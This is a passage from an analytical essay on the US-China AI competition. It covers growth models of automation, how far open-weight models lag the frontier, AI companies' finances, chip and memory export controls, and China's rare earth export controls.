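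Restrepo assumes that computers can control machines to do physical jobs, and he counts the energy for this as part of compute, so a shortage of robots can't separately limit output in his model. That may be reasonable for the distant future he describes, but it leaves out whether robots are scarce, which is the question that matters most in a contest between a country with models and one with factories.

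*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) reopens part of that question by assuming that physical work is much harder for computers. In its numerical example, an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computation as an hour of cognitive work, and compute grows by about 22% a year. AI can do all the cognitive work after 11.5 years, but it can't do all the physical work until about year 92. In the decades between, workers keep half of all income by doing physical jobs.

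Bara assumed these inputs and calls them rough estimates, and small corrections to them change the dates a great deal. The gap between the two dates is the time compute takes to grow ten-million-fold. That is about 81 years if compute grows 22% a year, but about 18 years if it grows 2.5-fold a year, as the supply of AI chips has since 2024.

The example's starting level of compute also looks wrong. The paper's introduction puts the world's AI computing capacity at 10^22 operations per second, but the example uses 10^22 operations per year, which is about 32 million times less. Correcting this alone would bring the date for physical work forward from year 92 to about year six, and AI could do the cognitive work from the start. The example would also need a correction in the other direction, because it has only about 500,000 full-time workers, and replacing everyone in a real economy would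 take far more compute.

Current robots are also evidence against such a large gap in computation, because they run on fairly small models and are limited mainly by a lack of training data. Physical automation might still take decades longer than cognitive automation, but if so, the cause will probably be data, hardware or the time it takes to build and install machines.

Bara also assumes an elasticity of 1, so in his example abundant thinking could raise output without limit even while people did all the physical work. With an elasticity of 0.5, waiting for AI to learn physical work would mean losing much more output. On his equal weights, output could at most double before then, unless people found other ways to do more physical work.

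### Research or ordinary jobs

A country that leads in AI models has to decide where to use them. The argument for an intelligence explosion implies that research should come first. *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, Epoch AI, 2025) argues that AI will create more value by doing ordinary jobs throughout the economy than by doing R&D.

From 1988 to 2022, American output per hour rose by about 1.9% a year. Private research and development contributed about 0.2 percentage points of this, and public research is estimated to have added about as much, so research accounted for only about 20% of the growth. About half came from giving workers more equipment, and the rest from sources such as better management and learning on the job.

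The United States invests about $5 trillion a year in buildings and equipment, compared with about $1 trillion in private research. It spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour. A 1% increase in labour raises output by about 0.6%, which by one estimate is roughly five times the effect of a 1% increase in research. Replacing workers in ordinary jobs would therefore bring in more money than automating research, and much of that money could go into more equipment.

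Erdil and Barnett also think research is harder to automate than it looks. They went through 14 typical tasks of a medical scientist and judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six, such as writing papers and grant applications. Other tasks involve handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples or using an electron microscope. They expect that by the time AI could do a scientist's whole job, it would already be able to do most other jobs.

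AI research is a partial exception, since researchers do it mostly on computers. But Erdil and Barnett expect a shortage of computing power for experiments to limit it too. They note that with an elasticity of 0.7, a figure borrowed from manufacturing, the software feedback loop would stop after less than a tenfold improvement in efficiency. With equal weights, the formula above gives a limit of about fivefold.

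Critics have replied that companies may automate AI research early for practical reasons. AI researchers are expensive, so replacing them pays even if the first capable systems cost a lot to run. Their work suits trial and error, so a system that often makes mistakes can still be useful if it sometimes has a brilliant idea. The work is also lightly regulated, and AI companies know it better than any other. AI's rapid takeover of coding at Anthropic supports this argument. It is much weaker evidence about medicine or materials science, where someone still has to run the experiment.

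A second reply, which matters more to governments, is that economic value is a poor measure of power. Automating every call centre might add more to GDP than automating research on chips, hacking and weapons, but automating the research could do more for a country's military position. Critics also point out that better chip designs could speed up further AI progress, a possibility Erdil and Barnett barely discuss, and that a cure for cancer would be worth much more to people than it would add to output.

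The historical figures are also less conclusive than they seem. Research contributed little to growth partly because researchers were scarce and expensive. If AI multiplied research effort a thousandfold while ordinary labour only doubled, research could contribute most of the growth, even though each unit of research still had a smaller effect than a unit of labour. Private research may also be more valuable than it looks, because other firms receive many of its benefits.

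Even if Erdil and Barnett are right, the country with the best models doesn't clearly have the advantage. Their figure for the value of labour includes the work of drivers, builders and nurses, so a country would also need capable robots to capture all of it. Office work alone would still be an enormous market, but serving it would require chips and employers willing to use AI, and a slightly better model might not make much difference.

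### If people still do one task in 20

Binder accepts that some tasks may resist automation, but he thinks this would have little effect on growth. If AI and robots did 19 of every 20 tasks, the workers who used to do those 19 could move to the last one. Production could then grow 20-fold before the economy needed more people. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years, and Binder expects engineers to have automated the last tasks by then.

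His figure of 20 is cautious in that it doesn't assume anything can substitute for the last task. Jones and Tonetti consider a similar case, in which machines become infinitely productive at 95% of tasks and never do the other 5%. With an elasticity of 0.3, their formula gives a 3.6-fold increase in output if the same number of people do the remaining tasks. If everyone moved into those tasks, output would rise another 20-fold, or about 72-fold in total.

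But the argument works only when people have very few tasks left. If AI did all the cognitive work and people still had to do half of all work by hand, moving everyone into manual jobs could only double production. If people had to do one task in five, production could grow fivefold. Automating cognitive work without good robots would therefore usefully increase output, but by much less than the explosion Binder describes.

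Economists who emphasise weak links disagree with Binder mainly about how quickly machines will take over 95% of tasks. According to Jones and Tonetti, American businesses had automated about 81% of their tasks by 2023, and since 1950 they have automated about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year. At that rate, reducing the unautomated share from 19% to 5% would take almost 80 years. At the computer industry's rate, it would take a little over 30. Binder assumes an AI that can learn nearly all the remaining jobs within a short time, so historical rates would be a poor guide to its progress. A country with only today's models and robots could not automate the remaining tasks that quickly.

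Moving workers to new tasks also takes time, and some shortages have little to do with the number of workers. A former insurance clerk can probably learn to load trucks in a week, but not to maintain the machines in a chip plant. If only a few thousand specialists can do the last task, 20 times as many applicants won't immediately produce 20 times as much.

The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of output. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may keep for decades include comforting a patient with dementia, running a kindergarten class and playing professional sport. These jobs could limit GDP growth, because people would spend a growing share of their money on them as manufactured goods became cheap. They wouldn't limit the production of steel or drones, the kind of output Binder measures. Jones and Tonetti's example of rewiring a renovated building is more of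 a problem for his argument, because a country building thousands of factories also needs many electricians.

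## How long does a lead last, and who profits from it?

A lead in AI models or manufacturing is most valuable while rivals can't match it and customers will pay for it. Rivals usually match a new model within months, whereas a lead in making a difficult machine part can last for decades. Even so, investors have put far more money into models than into robots, and the largest profits have gone to Nvidia, which sells the chips that models run on.

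### How rivals copy a model

Developers learn from each other's papers, and sometimes just from knowing that an idea works. In September 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, without explaining how it had trained the model. DeepSeek released an open-weight reasoning model, R1, 130 days later and published its method, so the next company had much less to work out.

Followers can also train on answers from a rival's model, a form of distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If each answer were 2,000 tokens long, the total would be about 32 billion tokens. Anthropic charges $20 per million tokens for Claude Opus 5.5 output, according to *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra. At that price,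 those answers would cost about $640,000.

Distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a rival's model, is very cheap. But it works better for catching up than for overtaking, because the answers reflect only what the rival's model can already do. The follower also needs a good model of its own to start from and chips to train it on. A developer could prevent distillation by keeping its best model private, but then it couldn't sell access to that model.

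Someone who stole a model's weights could skip the training. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would fit on a portable drive or take about six hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Anthropic has limited how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights, to make theft slower and easier to notice. Weaker models have leaked before. In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. But a stolen model is out of date within months, and the thief still needs chips to run it.

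Companies can use an open-weight model without stealing it. Cursor, an American company that makes coding software, built its Composer 2.5 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and American firms such as Fireworks run Kimi K3 for customers on computers in the United States, according to Sacra. A strong Chinese release therefore helps every company that trails the frontier, including American ones. Anyone with enough chips can run an open-weight model once it matches today's best public models, so the lag of open-weight models is roughly the longest wait for those capabilities.

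### How far behind the followers are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time from the day a publicly available proprietary model first matched or beat its score to the day its developer published its weights. The scores come from an index by Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests models.

The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. It was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1 when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, so by 3 December it was 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. China therefore leads the United States by about three months in open-weight models, although it trails in proprietary ones.

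A Chinese developer's lag can be shorter than the lag measured from its published weights. The Next Web reported that Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, 12 days before it published the weights. The lag is 52 days when counted from the earlier date.

Epoch AI finds, using its Capabilities Index, that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. Its estimate from before then was three months, so they have not been steadily closing the gap.

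Other comparisons use narrower tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the lag from METR's data on the length of tasks a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a person would need. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, measures hacking and related skills. The British government's AI Security Institute has done the same, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The LessWrong post *how far behind are open models* compares results on public benchmarks with results on private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

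| Source | What it compares | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General index, at Kimi's release | 64 days |
| Raschka | General index, on 3 December | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | General index, average for 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Semafor | Hacking, August | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking, October | 6 to 7 months |
| LessWrong post | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
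| LessWrong post | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The last two rows suggest that some open-weight developers have tuned their models to well-known tests, so the usual figures probably overstate those models' abilities. The choice of tests can change the estimated lead even more. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B only 71 days behind the frontier when it came out in July 2024. On the benchmarks in SemiAnalysis' *are open models catching up*, it was the first open-weight model to catch up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was by then more than a year old.

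### What the lag leaves out

A follower that lags by four months may need more than four months to reach today's frontier. Epoch AI puts the average gap at 8 points, and at the recent trend of 14 points a year, the frontier takes about seven months to gain that much. The measured lag is shorter because the frontier moves in jumps. When a new model far exceeds the old record, it passes many lower scores on the same day, and if a follower later reaches any of those scores, its lag is measured from that day.

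yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, gives an example from June. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, scored 51 on another Artificial Analysis index, which GPT-5.4 had matched 3.4 months earlier. But the best proprietary model by then was Claude Fable 5, with a score of 60.

A gap in time also doesn't show how much the difference matters to a customer. By Mozilla's figures, the length of task that proprietary models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means they can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. That is valuable to a customer who wants a model to work alone for 12 hours, but Mozilla finds that either kind of model will do for jobs of under eight hours.

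The most serious omission is unreleased models. Raschka notes that labs may have reached these scores earlier in private. If an American lab uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, a rival that is three months behind the public frontier is six months behind the lab. Chinese labs may have unreleased models too, so the true gap could be larger or smaller than the public one.

Only the models on sale matter to most businesses, but private models matter more for an intelligence explosion because labs would use them to do AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's share prospectus as saying that its core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if this plan fails. If the plan works, public releases could become a much less reliable guide to who is ahead.

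### Why factory skills spread more slowly

The harmonic reducer, a gearbox in many robot joints, is easy to describe but hard to make. Its three main pieces fit inside one another. A thin, flexible steel cup with teeth on the outside sits within a rigid steel ring with teeth on the inside. The motor turns an oval plug inside the cup, which presses the cup's teeth into the ring's at two opposite points.

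If the ring has 202 teeth and the cup has 200, each turn of the plug moves the cup back by two teeth, or a hundredth of a turn. The joint therefore turns 100 times more slowly than the motor and with much more force. It also has almost no slack, so the arm stops where it should.

The American inventor C. Walton Musser patented the design in the 1950s, so anyone could read how it worked. The cup is the hard part to make. It bends twice each time the plug turns, which at 2,000 turns a minute adds up to 2.4 billion bends in 10,000 hours. A tiny flaw in the steel or uneven heat treatment can make it crack, and badly cut teeth make the arm inaccurate.

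Engineers learn to avoid these faults by making many cups and finding out why they fail. Much of what they learn is tacit knowledge, which people can't fully write down. It also takes time to acquire. A 10,000-hour test takes almost 14 months of continuous running, although engineers can shorten it by using heavier loads. AI could suggest better steels and tooth shapes, but someone would still have to make the cups and test them until they wear out.

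Musser's patent expired in the 1970s, but Japan's Harmonic Drive Systems was still the dominant supplier decades later. Green Harmonic, the Suzhou company that now sells comparable reducers at much lower prices, was not founded until 2011.

A newcomer also needs suppliers of special steel, small bearings and grinding machines, preferably close enough to work with it on problems. It needs high volume too, because a production line that costs $50 million and lasts ten years adds $50 to the cost of each reducer at 100,000 units a year, but $500 at 10,000. Until it has enough customers, the newcomer has to sell at a loss, find a subsidy or make a much better product.

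Countries do lose manufacturing leads. American engineers built the first industrial robot, the Unimate, which General Motors began using at a plant in 1961. Its maker, Unimation, licensed the design to Kawasaki in 1968. Japanese factories then bought robots in large numbers, Japanese companies kept improving them, and by the 1980s Japan was the leading producer. Westinghouse bought Unimation in 1983 and sold it to the Swiss company Stäubli before the end of the decade.

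Japan's own lead has slowly eroded since then. Its factories supplied 52% of the world's industrial robots in 2016 and 45% in 2020, according to the International Federation of Robotics. At that rate, Japan's share would take about 19 years to halve.

Foreign suppliers have lost market share much faster in China, where local companies nearly doubled their share of installations between 2020 and 2024. Because China buys so many robots, Chinese suppliers' sales at home now account for almost a third of industrial robot installations worldwide. Their share by value is probably smaller, because their robots tend to be cheaper.

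Huge home markets helped Japan and China catch up. The United States invented the product, but other countries bought more of it, which gave their engineers more practice. A country that wants to keep a manufacturing lead therefore has to keep using the machines as well as making them.

A lead in models can also last for years, even though rivals match each model within a few months. American companies have stayed ahead by releasing better models before followers could catch up with the previous ones. An AI developer that stopped investing for a year would probably lose its entire lead, whereas a good reducer factory would keep some of its advantage.

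### One quarter of Anthropic and one year of robots

Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The quarter's total was slightly more than the value of a full year's industrial robot installations worldwide, which the International Federation of Robotics puts at $16.7 billion.

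The robot figure covers only the robots, at roughly $30,000 each. It leaves out grippers, safety fences, software and the engineers who install everything. For 2016, the federation estimated that complete systems were worth about $40 billion, three times as much as the robots alone. The robot figure also leaves out humanoids, drones, warehouse vehicles and machine tools.

Anthropic's figure covers one company and leaves out OpenAI, Google and everyone else. It is also revenue before any costs.

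Neither figure includes what customers gain. If each of the world's 5 million factory robots saved its owner $10,000 a year, the owners would gain $50 billion, three times what they spend on new robots each year. A company that pays $1 million for an AI model's work may likewise get far more in return. A country could make little money from selling robots and still gain a lot of leverage from owning them.

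### Who keeps the money

Selling access to a finished model appears to be very profitable. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving customers who paid it $16.3 billion (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*), which left about 85 cents of each dollar for everything else. Sacra's figures imply that Anthropic spent about $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in that time, so most of that spending went to research and other uses.

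Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter included $5 billion for expensive short-term capacity, and the company made an operating loss of $567 million. Its adjusted operating margin was 15%, but that excludes some charitable donations as well as stock-based pay, which is a real cost to shareholders.

The much larger losses in the headlines are less informative. The Associated Press's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports a loss of $104 billion over nine months, but $94 billion of that was an accounting charge for financing agreements. Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion in cash over the same period.

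OpenAI lost $20.9 billion from operations in 2025 on revenue of $13.1 billion, and close to half of its $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Microsoft and the other cloud companies in turn spend much of what they earn on chips.

The table compares these results with those of companies that make chips and robots. The figures for Nvidia, Fanuc and Unitree come from their financial statements, with Fanuc's and Unitree's converted into dollars.

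| Company | Main business | Period | Revenue | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI models | July to September 2026 | $17 billion | Operating loss of $0.6 billion |
| OpenAI | AI models | 2025 | $13.1 billion | Operating loss of $20.9 billion |
| Nvidia | AI chips | Year to January 2026 | $216 billion | Operating profit of $130 billion |
| Fanuc | Robots and factory controls | Year to March 2025 | $5.2 billion | Operating profit of $1 billion |
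| Unitree | Humanoid and four-legged robots | 2025 | $0.24 billion | Net profit of $0.08 billion, without one-off items |

Nvidia's operating profit was almost eight times what the world spends on industrial robots in a year. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, was 71%. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of Nvidia's chips, had a gross margin of about 60% in 2025. TSMC is a manufacturer, so physical production can be as profitable as software when few other companies can do it.

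AI developers are trying to avoid paying Nvidia's prices. Anthropic leases Google's chips through Broadcom and has a 15-person team working on its own chips, according to Sacra. Google also runs its models on chips it designed. If these efforts succeed, some of Nvidia's profit will move to AI developers or their customers, though TSMC may well make the new chips too.

Fanuc, one of the largest robot makers, kept about 20% of its revenue as operating profit, which is good for a machinery company. Unitree's gross margin was about 60%, close to the chipmakers', but its annual revenue was only about as much as Anthropic's revenue for a day and a third. Its main customers for humanoids were researchers and educators, who will pay extra for a machine they can experiment with. Carmakers buying thousands of robots would bargain much harder, especially with more than 150 Chinese companies to choose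 from.

### Spending ahead of the revenue

Anthropic's investors are paying for profits they expect later. Its share sale in November valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). That is about 19 times its annualized revenue in October, which Sacra estimates at $80 billion.

The company has also committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that this total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments.

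About $70 billion is due in the first 12 months, and a total of $447.5 billion before 2031. Payments after the first year would average about $116 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue would have to grow by about 45% from its October rate to cover these payments alone. That looks easy for a company whose revenue grew 47% in a single quarter, but it would be much harder if growth stalled.

Anthropic can't cancel about 70% of the $630 billion in infrastructure contracts listed in its first filing, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). Its customers have committed to far less. Anthropic had $13.8 billion in contracted future revenue at the end of September, and Kahn reports that many customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Fanuc can also suffer when orders fall, but it hasn't committed to spending many times its annual revenue.

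### Will models become a commodity?

People who doubt that AI developers will stay profitable expect models to become a commodity, so interchangeable that buyers choose mainly on price. Their best evidence is how closely open-weight models follow the leading ones. Mozilla found in September that the best open-weight model was three points behind the leader on Artificial Analysis's index, at 60% of the price. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes a chief executive who calls the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential".

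A common reply, made in Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, is that open-weight models make a task much cheaper once they can do it, but the best proprietary models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, and many people pay for those. If this is right, the price of any fixed ability can collapse, as cost measurements by Epoch AI and MIT suggest, while total spending on the newest models keeps rising.

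Anthropic's results mostly support the reply so far. Price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters, but total revenue still rose by $5.4 billion because customers used its models so much more. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, so a strong open-weight alternative was available for most of that time. Anthropic also charges $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5.1, five times its price for Sonnet 5.5, which buyers wouldn't pay if they thought the models were interchangeable.

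But buyers' willingness to pay for the best model doesn't make them loyal to its developer. Sacra says companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic, and move work between them as new releases change which is better. Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic began competing with it. Mowshowitz links Anthropic's slower third-quarter growth partly to a period when its models were weaker relative to rivals'. On that view, a better proprietary model threatened Anthropic more than a cheap open-weight one did.

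High prices may also be partly due to the shortage of compute. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (1 June 2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. When every available chip is busy, developers can charge a good price even for an ordinary model. A better test of the commodity argument will come when the data centres now under construction open and developers have spare capacity to fill.

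The market will probably split by task. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open-weight models will win a growing share of repetitive work, such as routine office processes. These processes change little from year to year, so once a cheap model can handle them reliably, a business has little reason to pay for a better one. In research, difficult programming and long unsupervised projects, a slightly better model may be worth paying for because it may succeed where the cheaper one fails. Proprietary developers might also pull ahead by training continuously on feedback from their users, which a company that only publishes weights would find hard to match.

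The premium for the best proprietary models depends on continued progress. If those models stopped improving, open-weight models would probably match them in less than a year, and competition would push prices towards the cost of running the models. Developers' large margins on finished models would then shrink, while their compute contracts would still bind them for years. Most of the gain would go to the businesses that use AI, including factories that had never paid for a frontier model.

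## What can each side withhold from the other?

A country that leads in something its rivals need can sell it or refuse to. How much a refusal hurts depends on how many others could supply it, how long users take to find a substitute, and how much the supplier loses by not selling.

Cheap inputs can be the most dangerous ones to lose. If a $20,000 robot contains $200 of magnets, a country that stops selling the magnets loses $200 in sales per robot, while the robot maker loses a $20,000 sale. The robot maker would pay ten times as much for magnets from somewhere else, because that would add only $1,800 to the cost of the robot, or 9% of its price. Prices that high attract new suppliers, so the damage lasts about as long as they need to start production.

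### Access to models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order applied even to foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. It arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). That evening the company switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, presumably because it had no quick way to check each user's nationality. The department lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, as Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports.

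The episode is good evidence of how fast a government can withdraw a model. It is little help in judging whether the threat of withdrawal would make another country give way, because the government was not trying to get anything from a foreign country. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way of getting past Fable's safeguards, and it replied that the method had revealed only a few minor software flaws. A senior official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" in responding to these concerns had led to the order (Lawrence 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

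Customers could easily find a substitute. Anthropic's other models kept working, and the company said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do what had alarmed the government. Fable had been on general sale only since earlier that week, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), so few customers can have built much around it. Mythos was available only to a small group. A company that had spent a year fitting its software to one model would have had more trouble switching, because it would need to retest everything with another.

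The United States could do more damage by withdrawing every American frontier model at once. It would gain little against China, because OpenAI and Anthropic already refuse to serve Chinese customers, though some get in through fraudulent accounts. The withdrawal would mostly hurt countries on good terms with Washington. The British government's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before the model's release, yet British users lost access as completely as anyone else.

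A foreign government can protect itself by keeping open-weight models on its own computers, where nobody can switch them off. Its models would then be about four months behind the frontier, on recent averages. That lag would hurt research or cyber defence but would be tolerable for most office work.

A broad withdrawal would also be expensive for American developers. If a third of Anthropic's revenue came from abroad, losing it would cost about $27 billion a year at October's rate, and the company would still owe as much for compute as before. Model access therefore fails two of the three tests of a good chokepoint, since close substitutes exist and the supplier would lose substantial revenue. However, a cutoff would take effect within hours, because users can't stockpile a model that runs on someone else's computers.

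### Chips and the machines that make them

Chips are much harder to replace. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and in December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory. Chinese companies also can't legally use foreign plants to make their most advanced AI chips.

In a September 2026 report, Epoch AI forecast that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would make about 1.5 million AI chips that year, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Its best one has about half the computing power of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. In total, Huawei's chips for the year will have the computing power of 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's total of 23 million.

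American controls cause this gap partly by preventing China from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes most of Huawei's processors, has to print fine patterns in several passes on older machines, which is slower and wastes more chips. It fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while TSMC's process for Nvidia's newest chips fits 224 million. Epoch doesn't expect Chinese lithography machines to solve the problem before 2030.

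Memory limits the number of good chips even more. The table shows where Epoch thinks Huawei will get the memory for this year's production.

| Source of memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled earlier | 430,000 |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Foreign high-bandwidth memory smuggled this year | 80,000 |

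Only 16% of the chips will have high-bandwidth memory made in China. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign memory in the last months before the ban, and Epoch expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. The ban has therefore taken about two years to have its full effect, and announcing it in advance would have helped China prepare even more.

If Huawei had to rely entirely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese factories supplied in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

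Chinese memory production is growing quickly, but Huawei's processors are falling further behind Nvidia's. If Huawei relies only on Chinese memory, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory in 2026 and gets 2.7 times as much computation from each gigabyte, giving it almost 200 times as much computation in total. By 2028 Nvidia would have 11 times the memory but nine times the computation per gigabyte, so its total would still be about 100 times Huawei's. In an optimistic case for 2030, Huawei would produce the equivalent of 12 million to 18 million H100s, less than a fifth of what Nvidia should be producing in 2028.

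These comparisons slightly understate Huawei's position. For running AI agents, the speed at which a chip reads its memory can matter more than its peak computation, and by that measure the gap in 2028 is 32-fold instead of 100-fold. Huawei's best chip may also read as much data per second for each dollar as Nvidia's. The company is good at joining thousands of chips into one system, and it plans to stack processors, which partly avoids the need for better lithography. US export controls leave out much of the equipment for stacking. But Huawei doesn't plan to stack its AI processors until 2030, two years after Nvidia is expected to do so with more advanced circuits.

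Other Chinese companies besides Huawei also make AI chips, and Chinese developers still use Nvidia's when they can get them. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, failed even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia's. Access to Nvidia's chips helps explain why China's models can be only months behind the frontier when it makes so few chips itself. Export controls limit how much AI work China can do more than they limit the quality of its best model, though quality may suffer too. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, immature domestic chips and a crackdown on distillation.

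American policy has been inconsistent. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The H200 was far better for training than anything else available in China, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. It also contains a type of memory that China isn't allowed to buy separately, so selling the chip undoes part of the memory ban.

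Refusing to sell chips to China seems to cost little at the moment, because compute is scarce and Nvidia can probably sell those chips elsewhere. The cost could grow later. *Decoupling Risks* (2025), from the American technology think tank ITIF, models a case in which American chip companies first lose 10% of their Chinese revenue and eventually all of it, while foreign competitors pick up the sales. The American companies would then have less money for research.

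The controls also create customers for Chinese equipment makers. An article in American Affairs argues that Chinese chip plants would otherwise have avoided inferior domestic tools, but the 2022 controls gave the plants a strong reason to try them. The tools improve as more plants use them, so the controls become less effective over time. On Epoch's figures, that will take until well after 2030 for the best AI chips.

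### Which economy a chip shortage would hurt more

AI chips are a small part of the chip trade, and a wider cut-off would also affect cars, phones and factory equipment. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply. It considered both a shock to Taiwan and a separation of the two economies.

The estimate uses input-output tables, as Binder's growth model does, to trace chips through the economy. Suppose a carmaker spends 1% of its revenue on chips and 20% on electronic modules, and the module makers spend 15% of theirs on chips. The carmaker then spends another 3% of its revenue on chips indirectly (15% of 20%), for a total of 4%. Much of this was hard to see in older official tables, which counted chips together with computers and other electronics. The OECD's *Vulnerabilities in the semiconductor supply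 chain* uses newer tables that count chips separately.

An input's share of cost is only a starting point for estimating the harm from losing it. A carmaker can't finish a car if it lacks a chip that costs a few dollars, and in 2021 chip shortages prevented companies from building millions of vehicles. Industries that directly use chips account for 5.3% of the world's value added, or almost $6 trillion, according to Insurance Journal (2026). That figure is a better indication of what a sudden shortage puts at risk, but it exaggerates the effect of a long one, since companies would redesign their products and give the remaining chips to the most valuable uses.

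The same article's estimates for a war over Taiwan also show China losing more than the United States, though by a smaller ratio of 1.7. In the first year, China's GDP would fall by 11% and America's by 6.6%. These figures cover the whole conflict, not just chips, so they don't contradict Epoch's. South Korea would lose 23% and Japan 14.7%, both more than China. The United States would find it hard to threaten a general chip shortage without frightening the allies whose companies it relies on.

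An economy-wide average can also hide losses in the industry that matters most here. Taiwan makes 62% of the world's most advanced processor chips, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* warns that a conflict would threaten the future of the American AI industry. The United States could lose a smaller share of GDP than China and still lose most of its supply of new AI chips.

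### Rare earths and magnets

China refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, several of which go into the strongest permanent magnets. These magnets consist mainly of iron, neodymium and boron. Manufacturers often add a little dysprosium or terbium so that the magnets keep their strength when a motor gets hot.

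China has used several controls, and only some are in force.

| Control | What it covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Ban on dual-use exports to American military users | In force |
| December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States; stricter checks on graphite | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium | In force |
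| October 2025 | Licences for five more rare earths, some technologies, battery materials and certain foreign products containing Chinese rare earths | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

China's April 2025 licence requirements reduced magnet exports within weeks. Chinese customs data show that exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, at roughly 1,200 tonnes. Ford stopped making its Explorer in Chicago for about a week that month because it was short of magnets, and the shortage also affected Tesla's work on Optimus. Exports recovered to more than 6,000 tonnes in August, after China began approving more licences, so for most factories the disruption lasted only a few months.

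China's October rare earth controls disrupted trade even though China suspended them before they were due to start on 8 November 2025. Exporters were unsure which licences they would need, shipments sat in ports, and some companies with valid permits held back deliveries, according to Project Blue's *China to suspend rare earth export controls for one year*.

The October announcement also helped China win a concession. Ten days earlier, the United States had issued its Affiliates Rule, which extended export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. Pillsbury's *China suspends export controls* explains that Washington suspended the rule for a year when China suspended its new controls. The threat of withholding rare earths was strong enough to stop this new restriction, but not to remove the main American controls on chips.

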